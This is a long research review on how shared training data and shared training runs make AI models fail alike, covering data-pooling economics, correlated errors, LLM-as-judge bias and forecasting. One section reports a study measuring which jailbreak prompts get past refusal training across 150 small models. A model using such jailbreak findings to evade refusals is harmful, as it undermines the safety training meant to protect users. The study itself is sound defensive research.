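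How often rules trained on the same dataset fail together depends on why they fail. Sometimes the dataset is unrepresentative, and almost any rule learned from it will make the same mistake. At other times the mistake depends on random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. Suppose three rules trained on the same dataset each have a 10% chance of getting some case wrong. All three will get it wrong 10% of the time if the data alone is responsible, but only 0.1% of the time if random choices alone are responsible. The 5% joint failure rate in the earlier example is about halfway between the two.

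Retraining with new random choices can't fix a mistake that comes from the data. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case the only remedy is more data, and they illustrate this with a rare group of qualified applicants. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to the group and the firms share a random sample of 1,000 people. The sample has a 37% chance of including nobody from the group, in which case all the firms may reject every member. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 people, and to 0.01% about 9,200. In general, the amount of data has to grow with the logarithm of one over the failure rate the firms will accept.

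This calculation is too optimistic for web text because it assumes random sampling. Filtering more pages with C4's word list, for example, would not have brought back the harmless LGBTQ pages it removed. A developer would have needed a different filter or another source to include them.

Cohen and colleagues also found a condition under which training several times on the same data does reduce the risk of joint failure. They call a training method replicable if it nearly always produces the same rule from different samples when its random choices stay the same. Because the sample hardly affects the result, the random choices must account for most of the errors. If each firm makes its own random choices, the chance that all the rules fail shrinks exponentially as firms are added. For some learning problems, having two firms each train on half the data also gives a better guarantee against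 joint failure than having both use one rule trained on all of it.

These theorems cover yes-or-no classification, and language models are far more complicated. But the distinction between the two sources of error still applies, and AI developers can differ in more ways than the theory allows for, including how they extract text from web pages.

### Why the same data can serve everyone

Common data may carry a risk of joint failure, but sharing it can also benefit society. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, start from the fact that data is nonrival, meaning that one firm's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. For example, any number of developers can train on the same web page.

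Suppose ten firms each hold one dataset of equal size. If they pool them, each firm trains on ten datasets instead of one, without anyone collecting new data. Letting another firm use an existing dataset takes almost no additional resources, so efficiency favors broad use. Privacy is one reason to limit sharing, and another is to preserve the incentive to collect and clean data.

Firms may hoard data because they fear that a rival will use it to replace them. Jones and Tonetti, in *Consumers should own their data*, give the example of Tesla's driving records. They argue that if other carmakers could use such data, cars would become safer and self-driving would arrive sooner. They propose that consumers own the data about themselves, because consumers would gain by selling it to many companies, while a company might prefer not to sell it. In their model, consumer ownership comes close to the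 best possible outcome.

The closest equivalent for text would be writers and publishers licensing their work to many developers at once. An exclusive contract gives up the main advantage of nonrivalry, although a publisher may prefer one if a developer will pay enough to keep the text from its competitors.

### When rivals choose to pool

Letting a rival use a dataset doesn't use up the data, but it can reduce the owner's profit. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, analyze this with a standard economic model of two firms. Each has some data, and more data lowers the cost of producing one unit of its product:

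cost = *a* + *b* ÷ *n*^*β*

Here *n* is the amount of data, *a* is the cost with a perfect machine-learning model, and *b* is the extra cost that data can reduce. A lower *β* means the task is harder to learn. Tsoy and Konstantinov show that the results are the same if data makes the product better instead of cheaper.

A further number, *γ*, measures how similar the products are. It is 0 if they don't compete and close to 1 if customers see them as nearly identical. Each firm decides how much to sell, taking into account that its rival is doing the same. Firm 1 then sells

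*q*₁ = (2 − *γ* − 2*c*₁ + *γc*₂) ÷ (4 − *γ*²)

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two firms' costs, and its profit is *q*₁². A firm gains when its own cost falls and loses when its rival's cost falls, and that loss is greater when the products are more alike.

Suppose the larger firm has 2 units of data and the smaller has 1, with *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.3 and *β* = 1. Their costs are 0.35 and 0.50. If they pool everything, each has 3 units and a cost of 0.30. The table shows their profits, multiplied by 1,000, when the products are fairly different (*γ* = 0.2) and when they are similar (*γ* = 0.8). It also shows what happens if only one firm contributes but both use the pool.

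| Who contributes data | Larger firm, different products | Smaller firm, different products | Larger firm, similar products | Smaller firm, similar products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.8 | 48.3 | 71.7 | 20.4 |
| Both | 101.2 | 101.2 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Only the larger | 85.8 | 102.9 | 48.5 | 68.6 |
| Only the smaller | 107.8 | 47.2 | 88.6 | 17.1 |

When the products are different, pooling raises the larger firm's profit by 10% and more than doubles the smaller firm's. When they are similar, the smaller firm's profit triples but the larger firm's falls by 13%, so the larger firm will refuse. With these amounts of data, the larger firm agrees to pool only if *γ* is below 0.5.

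That refusal is bad for customers because, with similar products, pooling would lower the two firms' prices from 0.62 and 0.64 to 0.55. The firms' combined profit would also rise, from 92 to 125, so the smaller firm could afford to pay the larger one to take part. Tsoy and Konstantinov don't model such payments. A firm that could charge for its data would agree to share more often than they predict.

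Their general theorem is that if products compete, a firm will pool all its data only with a rival that has a large enough share of the combined data. The required share is higher when the products are more alike and when firms compete by setting prices. In the example, price competition lowers the cutoff for *γ* from 0.5 to 0.45. Firms are more willing to share when the task is harder to learn, because extra data is then worth more. If *β* is 0.5 instead of 1, the cutoff rises to 0.61.

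Firms can also share part of their data. Tsoy and Konstantinov predict a bargain in which the smaller firm always shares everything. When the products are similar, the larger firm in the example shares about 16% of its data, according to their approximate formula, and the two firms' profits rise by about 10% and 49%. If the larger firm had ten times as much data as its rival, it would share only about 0.1%, so a startup with little data to offer could expect almost none from a market leader.

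The details of these results depend on how customers behave. Tsoy and Konstantinov tried a version in which the products are identical and customers spend a fixed share of their income on them. In that version, the firm with more data never gained from full pooling, even when its rival had almost as much data.

Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) are more optimistic. In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, they study firms that compete on model quality while prices stay fixed, as on a hotel-booking site. A firm's profit depends on how many customers it attracts and how often its recommendations lead to a sale. Full pooling produces the highest total profit, but they consider it unlikely because it strengthens competitors. They prove that some partial sharing arrangement always leaves every firm better off than not sharing.

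One such arrangement gives every firm the same percentage increase in profit. The firm with the most data receives everyone else's, and the others receive just enough to keep the firms' relative market shares unchanged. Suppose a firm with *n* units of data sells to a fraction *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) of its visitors. If the larger firm starts with 2 units and the smaller with 1, the larger ends up with 3 and the smaller with about 1.29. If no other firms compete for the same customers, both firms' profits rise by 12.5%. In simulations with booking data from the travel site Expedia, the gains ranged from 8% to 68%. The gains were largest when the prediction task was hard and the firms started with similar amounts of data.

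This arrangement might persuade a leading firm to join a pool, but it would do little for competition. The smaller firm improves without catching up, and under the same formula a new company with no data or sales would receive nothing. A pool can therefore benefit all its members while leaving the entry barrier unchanged, or even raising it, since newcomers would face stronger incumbents.

None of these models describes Common Crawl well, because any developer can download it. They apply better to data that developers hold privately, such as users' conversations, licensed text and training examples written by paid experts. The models also assume that firms' data differs only in quantity. Two developers who have already trained on the same web pages would gain less by pooling their data than the models predict, because each would already have much of what the other offered.

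### Free-riding and poor data

A firm can agree to pool its data and then contribute none. In the table, each firm does better by using the pool without adding to it, whatever the other firm does. With different products, both firms gain if both contribute, but the larger firm can raise its profit from 101 to 108 by secretly withholding its data. With similar products, withholding it raises the larger firm's profit from 62.5 to 88.6. The smaller firm, having shared its own data, would then be worse off than if it had never joined.

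The problem gets worse as a pool grows. Suppose that cleaning a batch of text costs a developer $3 and is worth $1 to each of ten members. The work would be worth $10 to the group, but the developer who does it would lose $2, so nobody does it. In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) study federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without handing over their raw data. They prove that simple pooling can lead to "catastrophic" free-riding that wipes out the benefits of sharing. They also prove that giving less accurate models to members who contribute less can prevent free-riding without any payments.

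That remedy only works if the pool can withhold something. The publisher of an open corpus cannot withhold it, so the supply of open data depends on donors, public money, reputation and companies that profit in other ways. NVIDIA, for instance, sells the chips that people use to train on its datasets.

A firm can also contribute some of its data and hide the rest. It still trains on the hidden data, so hiding it hurts competitors more than the firm. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that their equal-gain arrangement removes this incentive, provided that each extra unit of data helps less than the one before. Real data did not fit that condition perfectly, but in the Expedia simulations a firm could gain at most 0.04% if it alone hid data, and at most 1.4% if two firms did.

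Their proof covers only the quantity of data. A firm could meet its quota with duplicates, spam or cheap model-written text while keeping its best material. It could also plant errors without harming its own models, because only it would know which records to remove. Rivals who pool data therefore need a way to test quality as well as count records. The pool's manager could train small models with and without each contribution, much as developers of open corpora already do to compare filters. This test would probably catch spam more reliably than a few carefully planted falsehoods.

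The incentives are different for data used in safety filtering. A list of web pages that contain instructions for making weapons would help a competitor's safety team but attract few customers, so a firm would lose little by sharing it. The list's limited appeal to customers also weakens the reward for compiling it. On this reasoning, rivals should be fairly willing to share safety data they already have but too slow to pay for more.

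### Predictions that evidence can test

If shared data causes joint failure, models trained on the same corpus should fail together more often than models trained on different corpora, even on questions of equal difficulty. Retraining the models on the same data with new random seeds should leave most of their shared errors, while changing the data should remove many of them. If retraining alone removes the errors, the corpus was not the main cause. The effect should be strongest for rare subjects, where a few missing or false pages can change much of what a model learns.

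Pairs of released models that share more training data should make more of the same mistakes. To test this, researchers would have to control for the models' accuracy and the questions' difficulty, and know what the developers trained on. A change to a widely used corpus should also affect many models in the same direction, whether someone removes dangerous material or plants false claims.

The incentive models predict that data pools will form mainly among firms whose products differ, or among rivals with similar amounts of data. They also predict that market leaders will rarely share valuable private data with small direct competitors unless someone pays or compels them. New developers would therefore benefit more from open corpora than from private pools. Pool members would contribute less data, and data of lower quality, if nobody checked what they put in.

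## Training experiments: whether the same data produces the same behavior

The prediction is that shared errors mostly persist when models are retrained on the same data, but not when the data changes. Researchers cannot test this cleanly with released models, which differ in size, design and post-training as well as in data. They have to train many models themselves and change only the data. Few have done so, because every comparison requires more training. The models in these experiments are also far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots.

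### Sharing records about people

An early test, *Picking on the Same Person*, used records about people instead of web text. One dataset described 1,000 German loan contracts, and another held US census answers from 3.6 million people. A longer version of the paper adds data on 21,790 American law students.

For each dataset, Bommasani and colleagues trained separate models to predict two or three facts about the same people. With the census data, one model predicted whether a person had a job, another predicted their income relative to the poverty line, and a third predicted whether they had health insurance. They counted a joint failure when every model was wrong about the same person, and they measured the joint-failure ratio.

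The researchers trained models under two conditions. In the shared condition, all the models trained on the same random sample of people. In the separate condition, each model trained on its own sample of the same size, and no person appeared in more than one sample. The researchers ran each comparison 25 times and tried four kinds of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

Models generally failed together more often when they shared training data, even though their individual error rates were almost the same in both conditions, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the difference. Comparing only racial groups in the census data would also have missed it, because the additional joint failures fell on particular individuals and barely showed up in the group averages.

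The additional joint failures under shared data probably come mostly from gaps in a small sample, such as a rare group that it happens to miss. Sharing made the most difference when there was little training data. Models trained on separate data sometimes had as many joint failures or more, partly because people whom every model fails are rare, so their number varies a lot between trials.

Even the "separate" models learned from samples of the same population, so the experiment measured only the added effect of sharing the exact records. This effect was weakest when the samples were large, as they are for two developers who each take trillions of tokens from Common Crawl. But a larger sample does not correct the bias introduced by a filter such as C4's word list.

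Bommasani and colleagues also tested the effect of sharing a pretrained model. They expected final models that had more in common to fail together more often, but the results were mixed. For images, they trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They trained some models on these photographs alone. For others, they started from CLIP, which OpenAI had pretrained on a huge collection of captioned images, and either adjusted all of CLIP or added a small classifier on top of it.

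The models that did not use CLIP had the most joint failures, the opposite of the prediction. Bommasani and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that these models had learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others. If they are right, joint failure can be less likely with a broad shared source than with a narrow one, even though more developers depend on the broad one.

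Among the models that did use CLIP, those that left it unchanged failed together more often than those that adjusted it, as predicted. The same was true of text classifiers built on RoBERTa, an older language model. However, changing 0.08% of RoBERTa's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reduced joint failure about as much as changing all of them, so the proportion of shared parameters is a poor guide to how often models fail together. The text classifiers were tested on unrelated material, such as film reviews and news articles, so researchers could compare failures by the gender a text mentioned but could not tell whether the models failed on the same texts.

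### Separating the data from the training run

An experiment on language models comes closer to AI developers' situation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model's weaknesses depend on its pretraining data and how much on chance events during pretraining. A jailbreak is a harmful request worded to get past a model's training to refuse, and a model "breaks" on it when it does not refuse.

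The experiment used existing models from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well small experiments predict which data works best. The study pretrained models on 25 data recipes, including C4, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and many variants. For each recipe there are three models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The three differ only in the random seed, which determines a model's initial parameters and the order of the training text.

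Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 models. They collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and an automatic judge recorded which answers were refusals. From this they calculated how often each model did not refuse each prompt, as a percentage.

They then calculated the correlation between the lists of every pair of models. A correlation of 1 means the two lists rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means one list doesn't help predict the other. A percentage based on twenty answers is only approximate, so even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. The researchers corrected for this noise, which for one recipe raised the average correlation between models from the same pretraining run from 0.930 to 0.985.

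The last column of the table uses a stricter test. A prompt "reliably" breaks a model if, at least 90% of the time, the model fails to refuse it.

| What the two models have in common | Pairs | Average correlation | If a prompt reliably breaks one model, how often it reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 75 | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same recipe, but different runs | 300 | 0.811 | 60.9% |
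| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Pretraining again on the same recipe lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The averages were in the same order for all 25 recipes.

The last column also gives a rough joint-failure ratio. By the judge's count, about 22% of the prompts reliably broke a typical model. If models broke independently, a prompt that reliably broke one would reliably break another 22% of the time. For models with different recipes, the actual figure is 58.7%, a ratio of about 2.7. Sharing a recipe raises the ratio only to about 2.8, while sharing a pretraining run raises it to about 3.5.

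This is the opposite of what we would expect if the choice of corpus were the main cause of shared errors. It also suggests that two companies building products on the same open model share many more weaknesses than two companies training their own models on the same corpus.

### Why an identical corpus gives different models

Pretraining is very sensitive to small disturbances. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more, starting from the same parameters and using the same data in the same order. Training chips do not always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences. In a separate check, runs that started identical had diverged after the first training step. The finished reruns correlated with the original and with each other at 0.844 on average, only slightly above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds on that recipe.

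Safety training then builds on what the pretrained model has learned. Whether a model refuses depends partly on an internal signal whose strength varies from prompt to prompt. When the researchers replaced one model's values of this signal with those from another run of the same recipe, its pattern of refusals moved about halfway toward the other model's. The two runs therefore seem to represent the same prompts somewhat differently, so identical safety training leads them to refuse different sets of prompts.

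Chance also makes data harder to evaluate. To learn which of two recipes produces safer models, a laboratory might train one model on each and compare how often they break. In this experiment, such a comparison ranked the recipes in the opposite order from the six-model averages 23% of the time. A laboratory should therefore train on a corpus more than once before crediting it with making a model safer.

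### Which prompts break a model, and how often

The data recipe barely changed which prompts broke a model, but it accounted for about 49% of the variance in how often models broke overall. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. The first two findings are compatible because the first is based on a correlation, which isn't affected by differences in how often models break overall.

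Suppose three models break on four prompts at these rates:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Prompt 2 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Prompt 3 | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Prompt 4 | 70% | 80% | 20% |
| Average | 35% | 45% | 35% |

Model B breaks 10 percentage points more often than Model A on every prompt, so the correlation between their per-prompt rates is exactly 1. Model C breaks as often as A on average, but the correlation between their rates is close to zero. Changing the recipe mostly shifted the rate by a similar amount across prompts, as in Model B. A new run also caused some change in which prompts broke the model most often, though much less than in Model C.

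The total variance, of which the recipe accounts for 49%, is also fairly small. The standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, was 3.5 percentage points between recipes, 2.7 between runs on one recipe and 2.1 between orders of the safety examples. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the recipe's share is 12.3 out of 24, or about half. After correction for the judge's errors, the average rate of breaking ranged from about 25% for the safest recipe to 35% for the least safe.

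The recipe's share is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70%. When a second automatic judge scored the answers, the share fell to 23%, below that of the pretraining run. On harmless prompts, where a refusal is a mistake, the recipe accounted for only 12%. The conclusion that data affects how often a model breaks is safer than any particular percentage.

The experiment does not establish why some recipes produce safer models. Recipes whose models scored higher on standard tests tended to produce models that broke less often, with a correlation of −0.41, so general ability may be part of the reason. Chang and colleagues did not test whether that correlation could be due to chance, and one unusual recipe may have strengthened it.

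### What the small effect of the recipe does not rule out

The 0.779 figure measures agreement between models whose data recipes have a lot in common. Magnusson and colleagues describe many of the recipes as filtered versions or mixtures of the same few corpora. Three, for example, mix DCLM-Baseline with Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, in different proportions. All 25 contain text from Common Crawl. The recipes differ in how they filter and mix web text, but none replaces it with another source.

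An extreme filter can matter more, as one recipe shows. It kept only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline's documents that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated most educational. Its models correlated with one another at 0.794, about as much as usual, but with other recipes' models at only 0.647. Switching from this recipe to another therefore lowered the correlation by 0.146, nearly as much as a new run did. These models also had the highest rate of breaking. A version that kept 10% of the documents was much less unusual, and its models correlated with other recipes' models at 0.748.

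The recipe was also detectable in the ordinary cases. The researchers correctly identified the recipe from a model's pattern of breaking for 24 of 50 models, compared with about 2 expected from guessing. The pretraining run was far easier to identify, and they got it right for all 75 models.

Agreement was also high because every model learned to refuse from the same examples. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with safety data from other public sources, and a new training run made about as much difference as before. But the models they compared still shared the same safety data. Models from two companies with different safety training would probably show agreement below 0.779.

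A comparison with OLMo 2 1B, which the Allen Institute pretrained separately, supports the same conclusion. Most of its pretraining data came from DCLM-Baseline, and its safety training followed nearly the same method. Yet it correlated at only 0.671 with the experiment's own DCLM-Baseline models, less than the average for two models with different recipes. OLMo 2 has a different design from those models and had much more training. Rival developers' models also differ in these ways, and such differences may reduce their similarity more than an ordinary change of filter would.

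Some prompts are also easier or harder for every model to refuse. For 1,212 of the prompts, Chang and colleagues could estimate how effective each general technique was and how readily models refused each underlying request. After they removed both effects, the correlation was 0.946 for models from the same run, 0.421 for different runs on one recipe and 0.365 for different recipes. So most of the agreement between separately pretrained models on these prompts came from techniques and requests that worked similarly on all of them. This shared difficulty could come from the prompts themselves or from the web text and safety examples that all the models shared, so subtracting it may remove part of the effect of common data.

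Finally, the models are tiny by current standards. The drop from a new run was 0.204 with 150 million parameters, 0.211 with 300 million and 0.171 with 1 billion. The drop might shrink further in larger models, leaving those models more alike. But the smallest models broke on most prompts, so the sizes are hard to compare, and three points are too few for a forecast.

Some evidence from larger models also suggests that the choice of corpus has a limited effect, though on a much simpler behavior. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined over 1,400 training checkpoints from models with up to 12 billion parameters. Some models had trained on the Pile and others on OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. The models went through the same phases in learning to predict words. Three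 factors could explain up to 98% of the variation in their predictions: how common a word is, how often it follows the words before it, and how closely its meaning fits the context.

Any large sample of English has similar word frequencies, so it makes sense that models trained on different samples learn them in similar ways. OpenWebText and the Pile are also not independent, since the Pile includes a successor to OpenWebText. And two models can predict ordinary words almost identically but respond differently to a question about an obscure fact or to a dangerous request.

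### Where repetitive answers come from

Models can also share behaviors that aren't failures. For example, chatbots asked for a metaphor about time very often compare it to a river. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) investigated which stage of training causes this. If the cause is post-training data, developers could add variety at that stage, since they increasingly make this data themselves. A preference that forms during pretraining would be harder to remove.

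The researchers first measured how repetitive four models were at successive stages of post-training. Two models were from the OLMo 3 family and two from Tülu 3, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended questions 50 times. The questions came from the Artificial Hivemind study, which had found that different companies' models often give similar answers to them. The researchers used another program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the answers to each question were.

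The answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, the first stage, in which a model imitates sample answers. For most questions, the average similarity was above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical. Later training on preferences and rewards increased the similarity only a little. The questions that produced the most repetitive answers tended to be the same at every stage.

Instruction tuning could have created this repetition or revealed something the model had already learned. To find out, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that taught it the form "X is a Y". None of the examples gave a metaphor for time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. When the researchers asked for 100 metaphors about each of these five subjects, one metaphor was still clearly the most common for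 every subject except hope.

The next version of the experiment added one metaphor for each subject to the training data and measured how often the model used it afterward. The added metaphor appeared in 48% to 92% of answers if it was already the model's most common one, but in only 1% to 12% if it had been the sixth most common. Training on implausible comparisons with food did not lead the model to use them. After training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, the model still most often compared time to a river, in 48% of its answers.

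Fine-tuning can introduce a preference as well as amplify one. Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify existing preferences, but in their own follow-up, the model started using the implausible metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. Five copies among about a thousand examples is a small share, so a phrase that recurs in a widely used post-training dataset could plausibly spread to many models.

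The researchers also looked for favorites in pretrained models that had received no instruction tuning. With a plain request to complete a metaphor, the answers varied. With a prompt that opened like a chatbot's reply, they became much more repetitive:

| Subject | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | OLMo 3 (Allen Institute) | Qwen3 (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
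| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

Models from three developers had the same favorite for two of the five subjects, and their favorites for a third, hope, were closely related. This shows that the preferences were present before formal post-training, at least with the right prompt. They may not have come from human writing, because pretraining data now includes text written by chatbots. A preference that formed in one company's chatbot could therefore reach a competitor's pretrained model.

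In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the pretraining text does not alone predict which comparisons models converge on. This does not contradict the finding that frequency and context explain most word predictions, because those predictions concern one word at a time in existing text, while a metaphor requires the model to choose among many acceptable ideas. The prompt also influences the choice. When the researchers gave pretrained models sample metaphors about nature, the models' answers shifted toward seeds, mist and fog.

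If frequency alone does not determine what models write, removing some of the "time is a river" sentences from a corpus might not make models much more original. The researchers did not test this or change the pretraining data in any other way. They examined when convergence appears, not which text causes it. They also covered only five subjects and fine-tuned only one model.

### The missing experiment

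None of these studies suggests that training on the same files is enough to make large models behave alike. In the census experiment, sharing exact records mattered most when there were few records. Jailbreak models that shared a recipe agreed only slightly more than models trained on different versions of the web. In the metaphor experiments, models showed preferences that were absent from the fine-tuning data. A reasonable interpretation is that models are alike mainly because they learn from the same broad body of writing, whichever filtered copy of it their developers choose.

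That interpretation goes beyond the evidence, because the studies measured different things. The census experiment had right answers, and a joint failure meant that every model gave the wrong answer for the same person. The jailbreak experiment measured refusals, and the main metaphor experiments compared a model's answers with other answers from the same model. Repetition in those experiments, such as always comparing time to a river, is not an error.

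The studies also leave out rare subjects, where the theory predicts the strongest effect. If several developers' filters removed the only accurate page about an obscure medicine, tests of metaphors and jailbreaks would not reveal the mistake their models shared.

A better experiment would train large models on sources with no text in common. Researchers could randomly divide the web's sites into two halves, train several models on each with the same post-training, and compare their errors on factual questions, including some about rare subjects. If models from different halves made the same mistakes as often as models from the same half, shared websites would not be the main cause of those mistakes. A more demanding version would compare web text with licensed books and archives that are not online. Those sources differ in style and subject as well as origin, so the researchers would also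 have to match the models' overall accuracy.

The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on A100 chips. Three runs on each half of the web would take about 90,000 hours, and the models would still be much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

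## Comparisons of released models: how alike their answers and errors are

Researchers can compare finished models without training new ones, so they can study the large commercial systems that the training experiments left out. They give many models the same questions and count how often the answers match. This is a good way to measure similarity, but it gives only weak evidence about the cause, because the models differ in much more than their training data.

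### The same wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions).

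On Helm, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. Chance-corrected agreement is the excess over chance, as a fraction of the largest excess possible:

chance-corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

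For Helm this is (0.60 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 0.40. The models behave as if a common cause led them to the same wrong answer about 40% of the time and they guessed independently the rest of the time.

Correcting for chance agreement makes tests with different numbers of options comparable. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models matched 42% of the time, a much lower raw rate. Over 80% of those questions have ten options, so chance agreement is 12.7% and the corrected figure is 0.34.

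Both corrected figures assume that the wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true. Suppose the three wrong options on a four-option question attract 70%, 20% and 10% of the wrong answers. When two models that err independently are both wrong, they would then choose the same option 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time. Against that baseline, an observed match rate of 60% gives a corrected agreement of only 0.13.

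It isn't obvious which baseline is right. Asked which planet has the most known moons, a model might wrongly choose Jupiter instead of Saturn because many older web pages say Jupiter. A baseline that adjusts for the popularity of that answer would then subtract the effect of training data that researchers want to measure. With the equal-odds baseline, by contrast, every popular mistake counts as evidence of a connection between models, including mistakes that any reasoner might make.

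Kim and colleagues also used regression, which estimates the separate contribution of several factors, to find out which pairs of models agree most. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often when both were wrong, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average ones on Helm, compared with 5 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

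Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Theirs counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, and subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. By chance they would both be right on 49% and choose the same wrong option on another 3%, or 52% in total. If they actually agree on 70%, their corrected agreement is (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. The full measure also uses the probability that a model gives to each option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one. It too treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen.

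Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group, leaving out pairs from the same developer. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty was not the main reason for the overlap. This is not a fully independent confirmation of Kim and colleagues' findings, because both studies used answers from the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

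The trend could also come partly from errors in the tests. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong official answer, and that models are as accurate on these questions as on the others. On the remaining 970, their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are right 70% of the time would then give the same answer on about 40% of the questions that the test marks both as getting wrong. For two models that are right 97% of the time, the figure would be about 94%, because almost all their shared "errors" would be correct answers marked as wrong. Real tests are less extreme, but wrong official answers could still inflate the measured agreement among the best models.

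### Models that judge other models

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another's answers, and shared errors make such grades unreliable. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others on 8,707 questions. The judges had no answer key and used their own knowledge to decide whether each written answer was correct. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of this correlation arises because better models both deserve higher scores and resemble good judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

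In one case, a large Qwen model from Alibaba judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model from Meta to be right 67% of the time. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

Kim and colleagues describe how a model used as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would give the same answer itself, which inflates the scores of weaker models that share its mistakes. A model more accurate than the judge gets no credit for correct answers that the judge would get wrong. Choosing a judge from another company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

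Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

effective judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten models with downloadable weights, used as judges, were worth only about 3.5 independent judges. A correlation of about 0.2 between judges' errors is enough to cause that reduction, and with that correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Model family, prompt style and training seed did not simply explain the shared errors.

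*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families together provided about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member. The judges were tested on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs on which people often disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may reflect ambiguous sentences.

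### Forecasts and ratings

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared models on forecasts instead of exam questions. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their companies have since replaced, for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

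The models might have learned some outcomes in training. To test for this, Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three were correct and extremely confident. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concludes that the three models work almost like a single forecaster.

That conclusion is too strong, because the same outcome is used to calculate every model's error. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters independently pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1. Both errors are zero or negative when an event happens, and zero or positive when it doesn't. The correlation between their errors is 0.75, about the same as Spiro found. The three models forecast much better than chance, so 0.75 isn't the right baseline for them. But without a suitable baseline, the correlations don't show how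 much the models' judgment has in common. The human figures can't provide one, because they come from earlier research and not from these questions.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) directly compared five models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had fine-tuned for forecasting differed more.

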